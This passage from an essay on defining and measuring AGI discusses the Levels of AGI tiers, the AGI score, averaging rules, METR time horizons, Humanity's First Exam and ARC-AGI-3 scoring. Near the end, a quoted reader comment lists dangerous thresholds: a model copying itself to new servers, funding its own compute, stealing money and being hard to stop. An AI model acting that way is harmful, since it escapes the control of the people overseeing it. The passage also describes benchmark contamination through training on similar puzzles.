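The usual solution is to restrict S to things that people do. This gives up Legg and Hutter's hope of a measure that isn't biased towards humans, but the system is going to work for humans, and human life is at least full of patterns. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, worked out the best-known version at Google DeepMind. They reviewed nine definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

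- Judge what a system can do, and ignore whether it thinks as people do or is conscious.
- Consider both the range of tasks and how well the system does them.
- Require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but don't require physical tasks.
- Judge potential and not deployment.
- Use tasks that people value in real life, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons, even if they are hard to score.
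- Describe several stages on the way to AGI instead of one finish line.

A system that could do a pharmacist's work qualifies under the principle about potential even if the law reserves that work for humans, because the legal restriction has no bearing on the system's ability. Morris and colleagues expect the system to demonstrate the ability in a test, so their sense of "potential" is stricter than that of Wang and Goertzel, who only required that the system could learn.

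Excluding physical tasks is more controversial. Morris and colleagues exclude them because most definitions concern non-physical tasks and because robotics lags behind the rest of AI. The second reason seems weak, since a definition shouldn't leave out tasks just because current AI is bad at them. They accept that physical skills make a system more general, and that a machine might need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks.

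Others think the body matters more than that. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) recounts the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument in the 1970s that real intelligence requires a body. Melanie Mitchell has criticised the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. If she is right, human tasks don't divide neatly into cognitive and physical ones. For example, a plumber works out where a leak is partly by feeling the pipes.

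The argument came up again in November 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, responded that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, meaning one that can drive itself wherever a person could. He said that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot could come close to doing what an 8-year-old does with no prior training.

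LeCun was attacking a claim about superintelligence, but his example raises the same problem for claims about AGI. One person replied online that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". This is partly fair, because a teenager arrives at her first driving lesson already knowing how objects move and that children run after balls. But 17 years is only about 150,000 hours, including nights, which is far less than billions. Another person said that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying customers. That changes the task from driving anywhere to driving where a company has chosen to offer rides. A third compared LeCun's remark to mocking ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". This third person may be right that the weakness is temporary, but a forecast about next year's cars isn't evidence of what a system can do now.

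LeCun's example combines a complaint about physical ability with one about how much data a machine needs to learn. A judge who leaves physical tasks out of S answers only the first complaint. Many tasks also fall near the border between physical and non-physical. Todd included piloting a drone among the things AI couldn't do in early 2026, though people do that sitting at a screen. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework that shares three authors with *Levels of AGI*, counts producing motor movements as part of one of its ten mental faculties.

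Chen avoids the problem by comparing people with AI agents that have senses and motor control like ours, so that a missing arm can't explain a failure. That's fair in theory, but few such agents exist. A more practical rule is to include a task in S if a competent person could do it with only the equipment the system has. Someone with just a phone and a computer can organise a bathroom renovation, so that task belongs in S even for a system with no body. Flying a drone belongs in S if the system has a camera feed and a set of controls, because a person could fly one with those. Carrying bricks is excluded for both systems. An AGI under this rule is an AGI for remote work, and the claim that it can replace the staff of a building site would require a larger S that includes physical work.

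### Which people set the standard?

Suppose one of the tasks is translating a Korean contract into English. The median adult worldwide can't read Korean, so a system that only guesses does about as well. A working translator sets a much higher standard, and an expert in Korean contract law sets a higher one still. The highest standard is humanity as a whole, if that means the best person in the world at each task. A system that met it would match the best translator, tax lawyer and puzzle-setter all at once, which no human has come close to doing.

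Morris and colleagues use most of these standards at different levels. Their scheme has one axis for performance and one for generality, which is either "narrow" or "general". In this table, the lower levels come from their paper and the two highest come from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. The last column shows where Morris and colleagues place other people's definitions of AGI.

| Level | Performance required | Definitions of AGI placed here |
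|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: language models are already AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg: can do the cognitive tasks people typically do |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work |
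| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | None |

A general system is at a given level if it reaches that level on *most* cognitive tasks. The version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at level 4 but classes them as narrow. The ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only level 1, because it was competent at short essays and simple programs but not yet at most other tasks. Agüera y Arcas and OpenAI could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because their definitions are three levels apart.

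The generality axis is cruder than the performance axis because it has only two columns, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Their criticism seems right, since a system that can do all office work but nothing visual is broader than a chess program but not fully general, and fits neither column well.

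Morris and colleagues compare a system only with "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against literate, fluent speakers. This raises the standard, and the rarer the skill, the more it does so. Suppose a fraction q of adults have a skill, and everyone without it does worse. The median skilled adult then does better than a fraction 1 − q/2 of all adults. The 50th percentile of skilled adults is therefore only the 55th percentile of all adults if 90% can do the task, such as reading a bus timetable, but the 99th if 2% can.

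No person could meet this standard across most cognitive tasks. A very good accountant usually cannot interpret medical scans or translate Korean. One objection is therefore that a definition of general intelligence should include at least the ordinary person, since people are our main example of it. Calling machines below "human level" because they lack the combined skills of many professions holds them to a standard that no individual human has met.

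Todd replies that beating random people isn't very interesting, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. That is a good reason to compare AI with skilled workers when the question is whether it could replace them. For example, a hospital needs to know how well a system reads scans compared with radiologists, rather than with average people.

But his reply doesn't show that the bus driver lacks general intelligence. Employers also don't ask one person to be an accountant, a radiologist and a translator. A system that can do all three jobs is worth more than any employee. "Competent AGI" is a reasonable name for it if we are comparing it with a workforce, but the level is much too high for a comparison with a single human mind.

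Burnell and colleagues also work on Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, but they propose a more ordinary comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They argue that real situations require knowledge people usually gain by growing up and being educated. They would give the sample and the system the same tasks in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. A system that scored above the human median in all ten would be an important result.

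Even this standard excludes most people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a person would have a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about one in a thousand, of being above the median in all of them. The true share is higher, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but it is still far below half. Burnell and colleagues also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample in every faculty. They point out that it is hard to measure the uncertainty of a maximum, which may depend on one remarkable volunteer.

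For someone who wants to give a system a job with no fixed description, the closest human comparison is a new employee, meaning an ordinary adult with the usual training for the work. The system would get the same training. S would then include whatever such a person could learn to do acceptably within, say, three months. This limit is arbitrary, but it excludes brain surgery and research mathematics while keeping most office work. An ordinary adult could learn to do any one of these jobs acceptably, but wouldn't have time to train for all of them.

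### Time, tools and training

A comparison with people has to specify the conditions they work under, as well as which people they are. A reader of Todd's essay commented that human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time allowed. An expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software.

Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 at checking 200 invoices for errors. Suppose also that an office clerk scores 30 with ten minutes and a pencil, 70 with a whole afternoon, and 95 with the afternoon and a spreadsheet. The model looks superhuman if the clerk gets ten minutes, but worse than an ordinary clerk if she gets the afternoon and the spreadsheet. A developer who wanted a flattering headline could get one by testing her without the spreadsheet.

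Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions and the same access to external tools, though it's hard to say what counts as the same when one of the test-takers is software. They also want to test the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. As they acknowledge, a model's intelligence then seems to depend on its harness (the software around it), much as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Someone comparing two models may want to remove these tools, but an employer deciding whether to use the system has no reason to, as long as the human workers it is compared with keep their tools too.

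The time allowed in a test can favour either the system or the people it is compared with. A system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, and in a self-driving car a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. A test should therefore have a deadline based on the job. If a customer needs an answer by Friday, it hardly matters whether the system takes four seconds or four hours.

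Training is the hardest allowance to equalise because the clerk has been to school and the model has read far more than she could in her lifetime. Legg and Hutter point out that solving a difficult problem immediately is mostly a matter of experience, while solving it eventually may require little intelligence, since a machine with enough time can try every answer. They see intelligence as the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows. This suggests that the test should fix the amount of new training and measure how well each side does with it. On the clerk's first day, someone explains how the firm codes its invoices, and for a few weeks a colleague corrects her mistakes. A model given only a one-page prompt has had less training for the job than she has, and a model trained on ten years of the firm's records has had much more.

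## Setting the pass mark: acceptable everywhere or good on average

In spring 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. According to R&D World, he expected it within a couple of years. He thought it would still be "jagged", meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easy, but that its "floor" would cover almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

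This is close to the okay-everywhere bar, with computer work as the range S. A jagged system can meet that bar if it does acceptably even on its worst tasks. Brockman's "almost" is harder to fit in, because if a system may fail at a few tasks, someone has to decide which ones and how many, and the rule is no longer p(s) ≥ a for every s.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the floor is much lower than Brockman suggests. He told an audience in October 2025 that the industry was betting about a trillion dollars on AGI being close. His examples of "stupid things" that models do include failing to label the parts of an elephant and drawing five hands when someone asked for three. Models may no longer make those mistakes, so a judge needs a pass mark that doesn't depend on whose examples are more recent.

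### Ten abilities and one score

Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a detailed attempt at such a pass mark. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a system needs 100% to count as AGI.

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of test results. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests may draw on a shared ability. The theory uses such patterns to group dozens of narrow abilities into broad ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities in one version of the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the six physical or sensory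 ones, such as touch and smell.

This table gives one sample task for each ability and the points, out of 10, that two OpenAI models earned.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the battery's warranty period in a manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens Janet has after buying several bags | 4 | 10 |
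| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around limited direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
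| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability breaks down into smaller tests with their own pass marks. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a system must score more than 85% on questions about everyday physical tasks and more than 80% on questions about morals, without searching the web. It earns all 3 points for writing if it scores 4 out of 6 on essays from the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants, without having memorised good answers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than set a fixed exam, so that anyone can grade a system by hand and use better tests as they appear. They also warn that developers sometimes train on questions very similar to those in the test, and suggest rewording the questions to catch this.

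GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its 57% can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. The scores behind that figure were uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new memories, and a system that can't store new memories can't learn on the job. It also got zero for visual reasoning, for avoiding invented facts, and for "adaptation", which here means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

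The score is an average, but the definition sets a strict pass mark of 100%. No ability can earn more than 10 points, so a system passes only with full marks in every one. At that mark, the average rule, which judges a system by its mean score, gives the same verdict as the lowest-score rule, which judges it by its worst. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also concludes that a jagged system, one strong in some abilities and weak in others, fails because it has to match the educated adult in all of them.

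But the smaller tests are not scored this strictly. A system gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two of three school-leaver exams (physics, chemistry and biology), and for social science if it does so in two of five. It could therefore reach 100% while knowing no biology or economics. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are testing for appreciable knowledge, not knowledge of every subject, which is fair because educated adults have gaps like these too. However, a system with a perfect AGI score could fail the okay-everywhere bar if S contains a biology question.

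The weights are open to more serious criticism. Adaptation is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as popular culture or moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Anyone who holds the two-part definition would give it far more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the approach for resting on a theory that psychologists did not develop to judge AI. It adds that the later choices about how to adapt the tests to machines, weight them and certify a result are discretionary and need to be disclosed. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable, and that their examples are in English and lean towards American culture.

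Human tests can also mislead when used on AI systems. A psychologist can learn quite a lot about a person from a short test of remembering digits, because someone who can repeat eight digits can almost certainly also remember what happened that morning. This inference relies on how abilities occur together in people. GPT-5 could hold a long document in its context and remember nothing of it the next day, so a tester can't assume that its performance on one memory task predicts its performance on others.

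### What an average can hide

The choice of rule matters once the pass mark is below 100%. Suppose two systems are scored out of 100 on ten abilities, and the first gets nine scores of 100 and one of 0, while the second gets 70 on all ten. A third way to combine scores is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

| System | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
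|---|---|---|---|
| Nine 100s and one 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten 70s | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A pass mark means little unless the rule is also stated. With a pass mark of 60, both systems pass under the average rule, but only the second passes under the lowest-score rule. With a pass mark of 75, only the first passes under the average rule, and neither passes under the lowest-score rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that an AI with a total score of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full set of scores alongside the total.

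A benchmark from November 2026 gives a real example. The testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial jobs, with five practice runs per job. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average of 71.0 out of 100, including full marks for playing a toy piano. Yet no model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher the models together put five dishes in the rack. An average of 71 sounds like a slightly clumsy housekeeper, but a household with this robot would still do all its own washing. (The scores include partial credit, so even the laundry attempts may have earned a few points.)

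Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the two rules. It uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are a system's n scores, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. M(p) approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches minus infinity. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 then gets 7% instead of 27%, and GPT-5 gets 24% instead of the 58% that Fourati took as its ordinary mean. Of the two invented systems, the one with nine perfect scores gets about 38%, while the one with ten 70s keeps its 70%.

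Fourati objects to using the lowest score because it changes only when the worst ability improves. A laboratory could raise nine abilities from 20 to 100 over five years, and the lowest score would still be 0 if another ability stayed there. This is a good reason not to measure progress by the lowest score, but a weaker reason not to use it to decide whether a system passes. A driving examiner can fail a candidate for going through a red light without recording how much the candidate's parking has improved.

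Fourati's percentages also depend on an arbitrary choice. A zero score would reduce many of the averages to zero, so the calculation replaces it with one millionth of a full score. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth would give about 31%, and keeping the zero would give 0. No memory test could distinguish a system with a millionth of human ability from one with a thousandth, so GPT-5's behaviour can't show which figure is right. The combined measure is partly affected too, because it includes the values of p at which zeros matter most.

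As support, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on a hard set of unfamiliar puzzles, closer to 24% than to 58%. But percentages on different tests can't be compared directly. If the puzzles had been easier, GPT-5 would have scored higher without becoming any more balanced.

A bigger question is whether the low score should measure a single ability or the work someone can do despite lacking it. A deaf accountant would score near zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence or is bad at her job. She reads her messages instead of listening to them. Models use workarounds too. They take in very long documents to make up for having no lasting memory, and they search the web to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality,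 because processing a long context takes a lot of computation and breaks down on work that builds up over days or weeks.

They are probably right about work that lasts for weeks. But if a workaround holds up, an employer has no reason to care that it is a workaround. The two-part definition is about situations, and the lowest-score rule makes more sense when applied to them. A judge then doesn't have to decide whether a file is really memory. A system that stores everything in a file can pass if it keeps the file in order and finds things when needed, but it will fail on a fortnight's work if the file has become a mess by then.

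### Getting it right every time

So far each score has been a single number, as if a system either could do a task or couldn't. In practice, a model may do the same task correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. For long tasks even a small failure rate is serious. If a job has 20 steps, each step goes right 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance of getting through without an error is

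0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To finish all twenty steps correctly 95% of the time, the system would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic for a system that notices and fixes its errors, but it may be optimistic for one that keeps building on an early mistake.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, includes reliability in its "time horizons". It measures the length of each task, mostly in software, by timing skilled people on it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, so it is always shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May 2026 METR's chart included an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more,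 and METR said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that the 80% horizon doubles about every four months.

Few firms would keep a worker who failed at half of his two-day jobs, or even at one in five of the shorter ones, so neither horizon marks an acceptable level of performance. Suppose a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work and completes half of its 16-hour tasks. It would then complete 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. Real failures don't occur at such a steady rate, so these figures aren't estimates for an actual model, but they show how much the choice between 50%, 80% and 99% can matter.

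Models are also unreliable on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a test of such tasks that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The test has 544 questions, with text or images, in 20 categories such as counting objects and identifying colours. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Each question had to be simple, easy to relate to, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong.

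*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the exam's questions come in families of four, with one original and three variations. The main score counts a family only if the model is right consistently, across variations and repeated attempts. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and could get at least one answer right in every family, but they averaged 85.8% on the consistency score. Faisal attributes the highest score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Some weaker models got far more families right at least once than they did consistently, with a gap of up to 80 percentage points.

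Part of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, and errs at random, will manage this about 89% of the time. The leading models do a little worse than that. Their result still gives good reason to doubt that 97% is nearly perfect, because people rely on such abilities hundreds of times a day.

The mistakes are concentrated, so random slips can't be the whole explanation. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text or symbols. If a model must be acceptable everywhere, a concentrated weakness is worse than a scattered one, because the model may fall below the pass mark in a whole kind of situation. A concentrated weakness can also be easier to manage, because a user who knows about it can avoid using the model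 for images.

The test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, since its designers chose questions partly because it was surprising to see a model get them wrong. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still fail, to keep the test up to date. Models had already improved a lot on it in the six months before its launch. High scores on today's version within a year would not be surprising, but by then the test may contain new questions.

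### Why no test can prove "everywhere"

A tester could draw situations at random from S to try to avoid the bias of hunting for failures. Even if a system then got 300 out of 300 right, that would not show that it works everywhere.

Passing 300 independent trials without a failure shows only that a system's failure rate is below about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A system that fails 1% of the time still has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of passing them all. In general, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n at the same level of confidence. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

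Even a very low failure rate wouldn't show that a system meets the okay-everywhere bar, because the failures might all be of one kind. Suppose one invoice in a thousand comes from a supplier who writes credit notes as negative invoices, and the system gets every one of these wrong. A test on 300 random invoices would include none of them about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), so most testers would see a perfect result even though the system always fails in one of the situations in S.

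Random trials also measure performance only on the collection from which the tester drew them. If all 300 invoices date from last year, they can't show what will happen when the tax rules change. The two-part definition implies competence in situations that nobody prepared for, which a tester can't put in the sample in advance.

Dividing S into kinds of situation and testing each one helps, but it takes many questions. Humanity's First Exam has about 27 questions per category on average. A model that got all 27 right could still have a failure rate of around 10% in that category, even if the questions were independent, which variations on one question are not. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% in any of the 20 categories would take about 6,000 questions, all answered correctly.

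Testers can therefore disprove "acceptable everywhere" with one clear and repeatable failure, but they can't prove it. The same is true of many useful claims, such as that a bridge is safe. Engineers run ordinary tests on the bridge and also search hard for conditions that would make it fall down. Testers of an AI system can likewise use a large random sample to measure how often it fails, and have people try to break it to find out where and how badly it fails. If those people search hard for several months and find only small, odd errors with nothing in common, that is much better evidence that the system meets the bar than another thousand random trials would be.

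### Is the bar worth having?

The best argument for requiring acceptable performance everywhere is that a single missing ability can block a whole job. Suppose a letting agent buys a system that writes adverts, answers tenants and checks contracts as well as anyone in the office, but can't tell from a photograph whether the warning light on a boiler is on. Its average score would be excellent. But tenants send such photographs at all hours, so someone must look at everything that comes in, and the agent still can't take a week off, which was the reason for buying the system.

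Some people think the word "general" already sets the pass mark. *AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, claimed that the models of that month were "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the name, although they still lacked continual learning and a body. One reader replied that narrow AI means AI that can do some things as well as a person but not others, so "AGI can't have exceptions" if the two terms are to differ.

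That reply goes too far, because it would mean that no person is generally intelligent either. Some adults can't recognise faces, many can't follow a map, and many very clever people are bad at filling in forms. People also get easy questions wrong, particularly when they have to answer several hundred on the same subject.

A second objection is that the line is vague. Another reader of the post predicted that even with the clearest definition, people would find a few things the system couldn't do, decide that these weren't very important, and call it AGI for most purposes. This is very likely true, and Brockman's "almost" is an example. But it shows only that people will disagree about systems near the line. A system that can't remember yesterday's instructions is far below it, and everyone can see that without deciding whether reading neon signs is essential.

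The most important objection for public policy is that a system can have large effects before it is okay at everything, which is also why the two-part definition was a poor warning sign. This can happen in ordinary jobs as well as in AI research. If the letting agent's system does 90% of the hours in the job, and one person can do the remaining 10% for ten agencies, nine of the ten people are no longer needed, even though the system fails the okay-everywhere bar in every agency. Another comment under *AGI is Here* lists other thresholds worth watching, including a model that can copy itself to a new server and earn enough money to pay for its own computing, and groups of models that would be as hard to stop as a criminal organisation. A model could steal money without being good at pictures, music or washing-up, though the commenter thought in February that AI had not yet reached any of these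 thresholds and that long-range planning was a major obstacle.

Another reader borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which friends climbing a mountain walk gradually into a cloud. It may not matter exactly when they entered it, but at some point they should rope themselves together. This is sensible advice about when to take precautions, but it doesn't help the letting agent decide whether to leave the system in charge on Friday.

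The bar is useful for that decision, as long as "acceptably" allows for the shortcomings of a decent new employee. She makes mistakes, so the pass mark has to be an error rate, and that rate should depend on the harm the errors do. Her employer can accept one typing error in a hundred letters, but not one payment in a hundred sent to the wrong account. If a letter arrives in Korean and she can't read it, she asks a colleague, and her employer counts that as doing the job properly. Guessing at a translation would not be acceptable. A system that asks for help when she would ask should get the same credit. There has to be a limit on asking, because otherwise a machine that forwarded every message to its owner would pass.

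## Testing adaptation to unfamiliar problems

A letting agent who leaves a system in charge for a week can't list every problem it will meet, and some will be new even to the people who built it. The two-part definition requires the system to cope with those problems too, so anyone judging it needs evidence that it can adapt. A high score on familiar work isn't such evidence, because a developer can build a system that scores well without adapting.

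### How training data can buy a score

An exam mark doesn't show how well a system would cope with a different exam. One system might pass after training on a million similar questions, while another earns the same mark after seeing three examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that developers can give a system any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that doing so hides how well the system generalises by itself.

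Examiners usually keep their questions secret, but this doesn't help much if they resemble public ones. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on his ideas. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could get around the secrecy. The developer has a model write and solve new puzzles in the style of the public ones, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Once the model has practised on millions of puzzles, any secret puzzle is likely to resemble one of them.

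The foundation thinks this happened to its own earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. Those puzzles consist of coloured squares, which a language model receives as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This was correct, but the prompt had neither explained the colour code nor named the test. The model had evidently seen a lot of this material before. It might have solved the puzzles without that practice, but its score can no longer show that it adapted.

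### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than how skilled it already is. His measure takes three things into account:

- Priors are what the system already knows about a task when it starts.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the task it has to work out beyond what its starting knowledge and the training examples cover.

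In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

I = average over tasks T of [ w(T) × θ(T) × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ], with the sum taken over every curriculum C

where

- T is one task in the chosen scope, and w(T) is how much people value skill at it;
- θ(T) is the level of skill the system has to reach;
- C is a curriculum, meaning one series of examples and feedback that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability;
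- GD is the generalisation difficulty, P the priors and E the experience, for that task and curriculum.

GD, P and E are each measured as a fraction of the information in a solution to the task. E can be greater than 1, because a slow learner may need the same hint several times.

For example, suppose two systems learn one task to the same level, there is only one possible curriculum, and w and θ are both 1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and both systems start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.4 of experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 2.8, so it scores 0.6/(0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2. The first is five times as intelligent by this measure, although both are equally skilled. If a third system's developer built in the whole solution, the system would have nothing left to work out, so its generalisation difficulty and its score would both be 0.

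The formula captures the problem with skill that comes from extensive built-in knowledge or training, but nobody can calculate it for a real model. It measures information by the length of the shortest possible program, which is uncomputable, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Someone must also choose the tasks and their weights. For language models, nobody knows P either, because training data drawn from much of the internet may already contain most of the solution in pieces.

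Chollet therefore also designed a test that needs very little prior knowledge, so that people and machines start on roughly equal terms.

### From coloured grids to games

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in each closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that a shape has an inside and an outside.

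The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by training briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 became the first language models to do well, by reasoning at length before they replied.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with rules that take several steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for a puzzle from the first test. The 2025 competition winner scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and ARC Prize's *Results* table lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on this test and 98.5% on the first.

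The foundation had already started on a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026 and consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. Only 25 are public. The foundation keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It made these private games harder than the public ones and unlike them, so that practising on the public games would help less.

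The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. In an imaginary game of this kind, she presses a key and a blue block slides until it hits a wall. She tries another key and it slides the other way. Then she notices a hollow outline the same size as the block, guesses that the block belongs there, and plans a route. *ARC-AGI-3* names the four abilities involved:

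- exploration, or acting in order to find things out;
- modelling, or working out the rules well enough to predict what an action will do;
- goal-setting, or deciding what to aim for when nobody has said;
- planning and execution, which includes changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they don't use green to mean "go". The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, which later levels combine with others. The designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries. They also checked whether games were too similar, which was probably the case if a single program could play two of them and was less than half the total length of two separate programs.

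### What the human players did

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true of people collectively, but most of the individuals it tested could not solve them all. It recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game once, without having seen it before. A game was eligible if at least two of them completed every level.

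ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. The private games are harder. A score of 100% therefore doesn't represent an ordinary person's performance. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

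The human standard is less typical than it sounds because it excludes people who got stuck. For each level, the foundation ranks the players who completed it by number of actions and uses the median player as the baseline. It originally used the second-best player, but found that one lucky early choice could then decide the baseline. On the last level of a hard game, the standard may come from the only two people who reached it.

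### Scoring a level

The score for a level depends on the number of actions the system takes, including those it spends finding out how the game works. If h is the human baseline and a is the system's number of actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

On a level with a baseline of 10 actions, a system that finishes in 10 actions scores 100%, and one that finishes in 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 25%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions, since a plain ratio would give the slower system 50%. The foundation stops a run once the system has taken five times as many actions as the median human, so any completed level earns at least about 4%, and an unfinished one earns nothing.

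Finishing in fewer actions than the baseline can earn up to 115%, which lets a system make up for a clumsy level elsewhere in the same game. (The formula as printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap of 1.15, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115%, and so does *VISTA* (2026), a later paper that uses the same scoring.)

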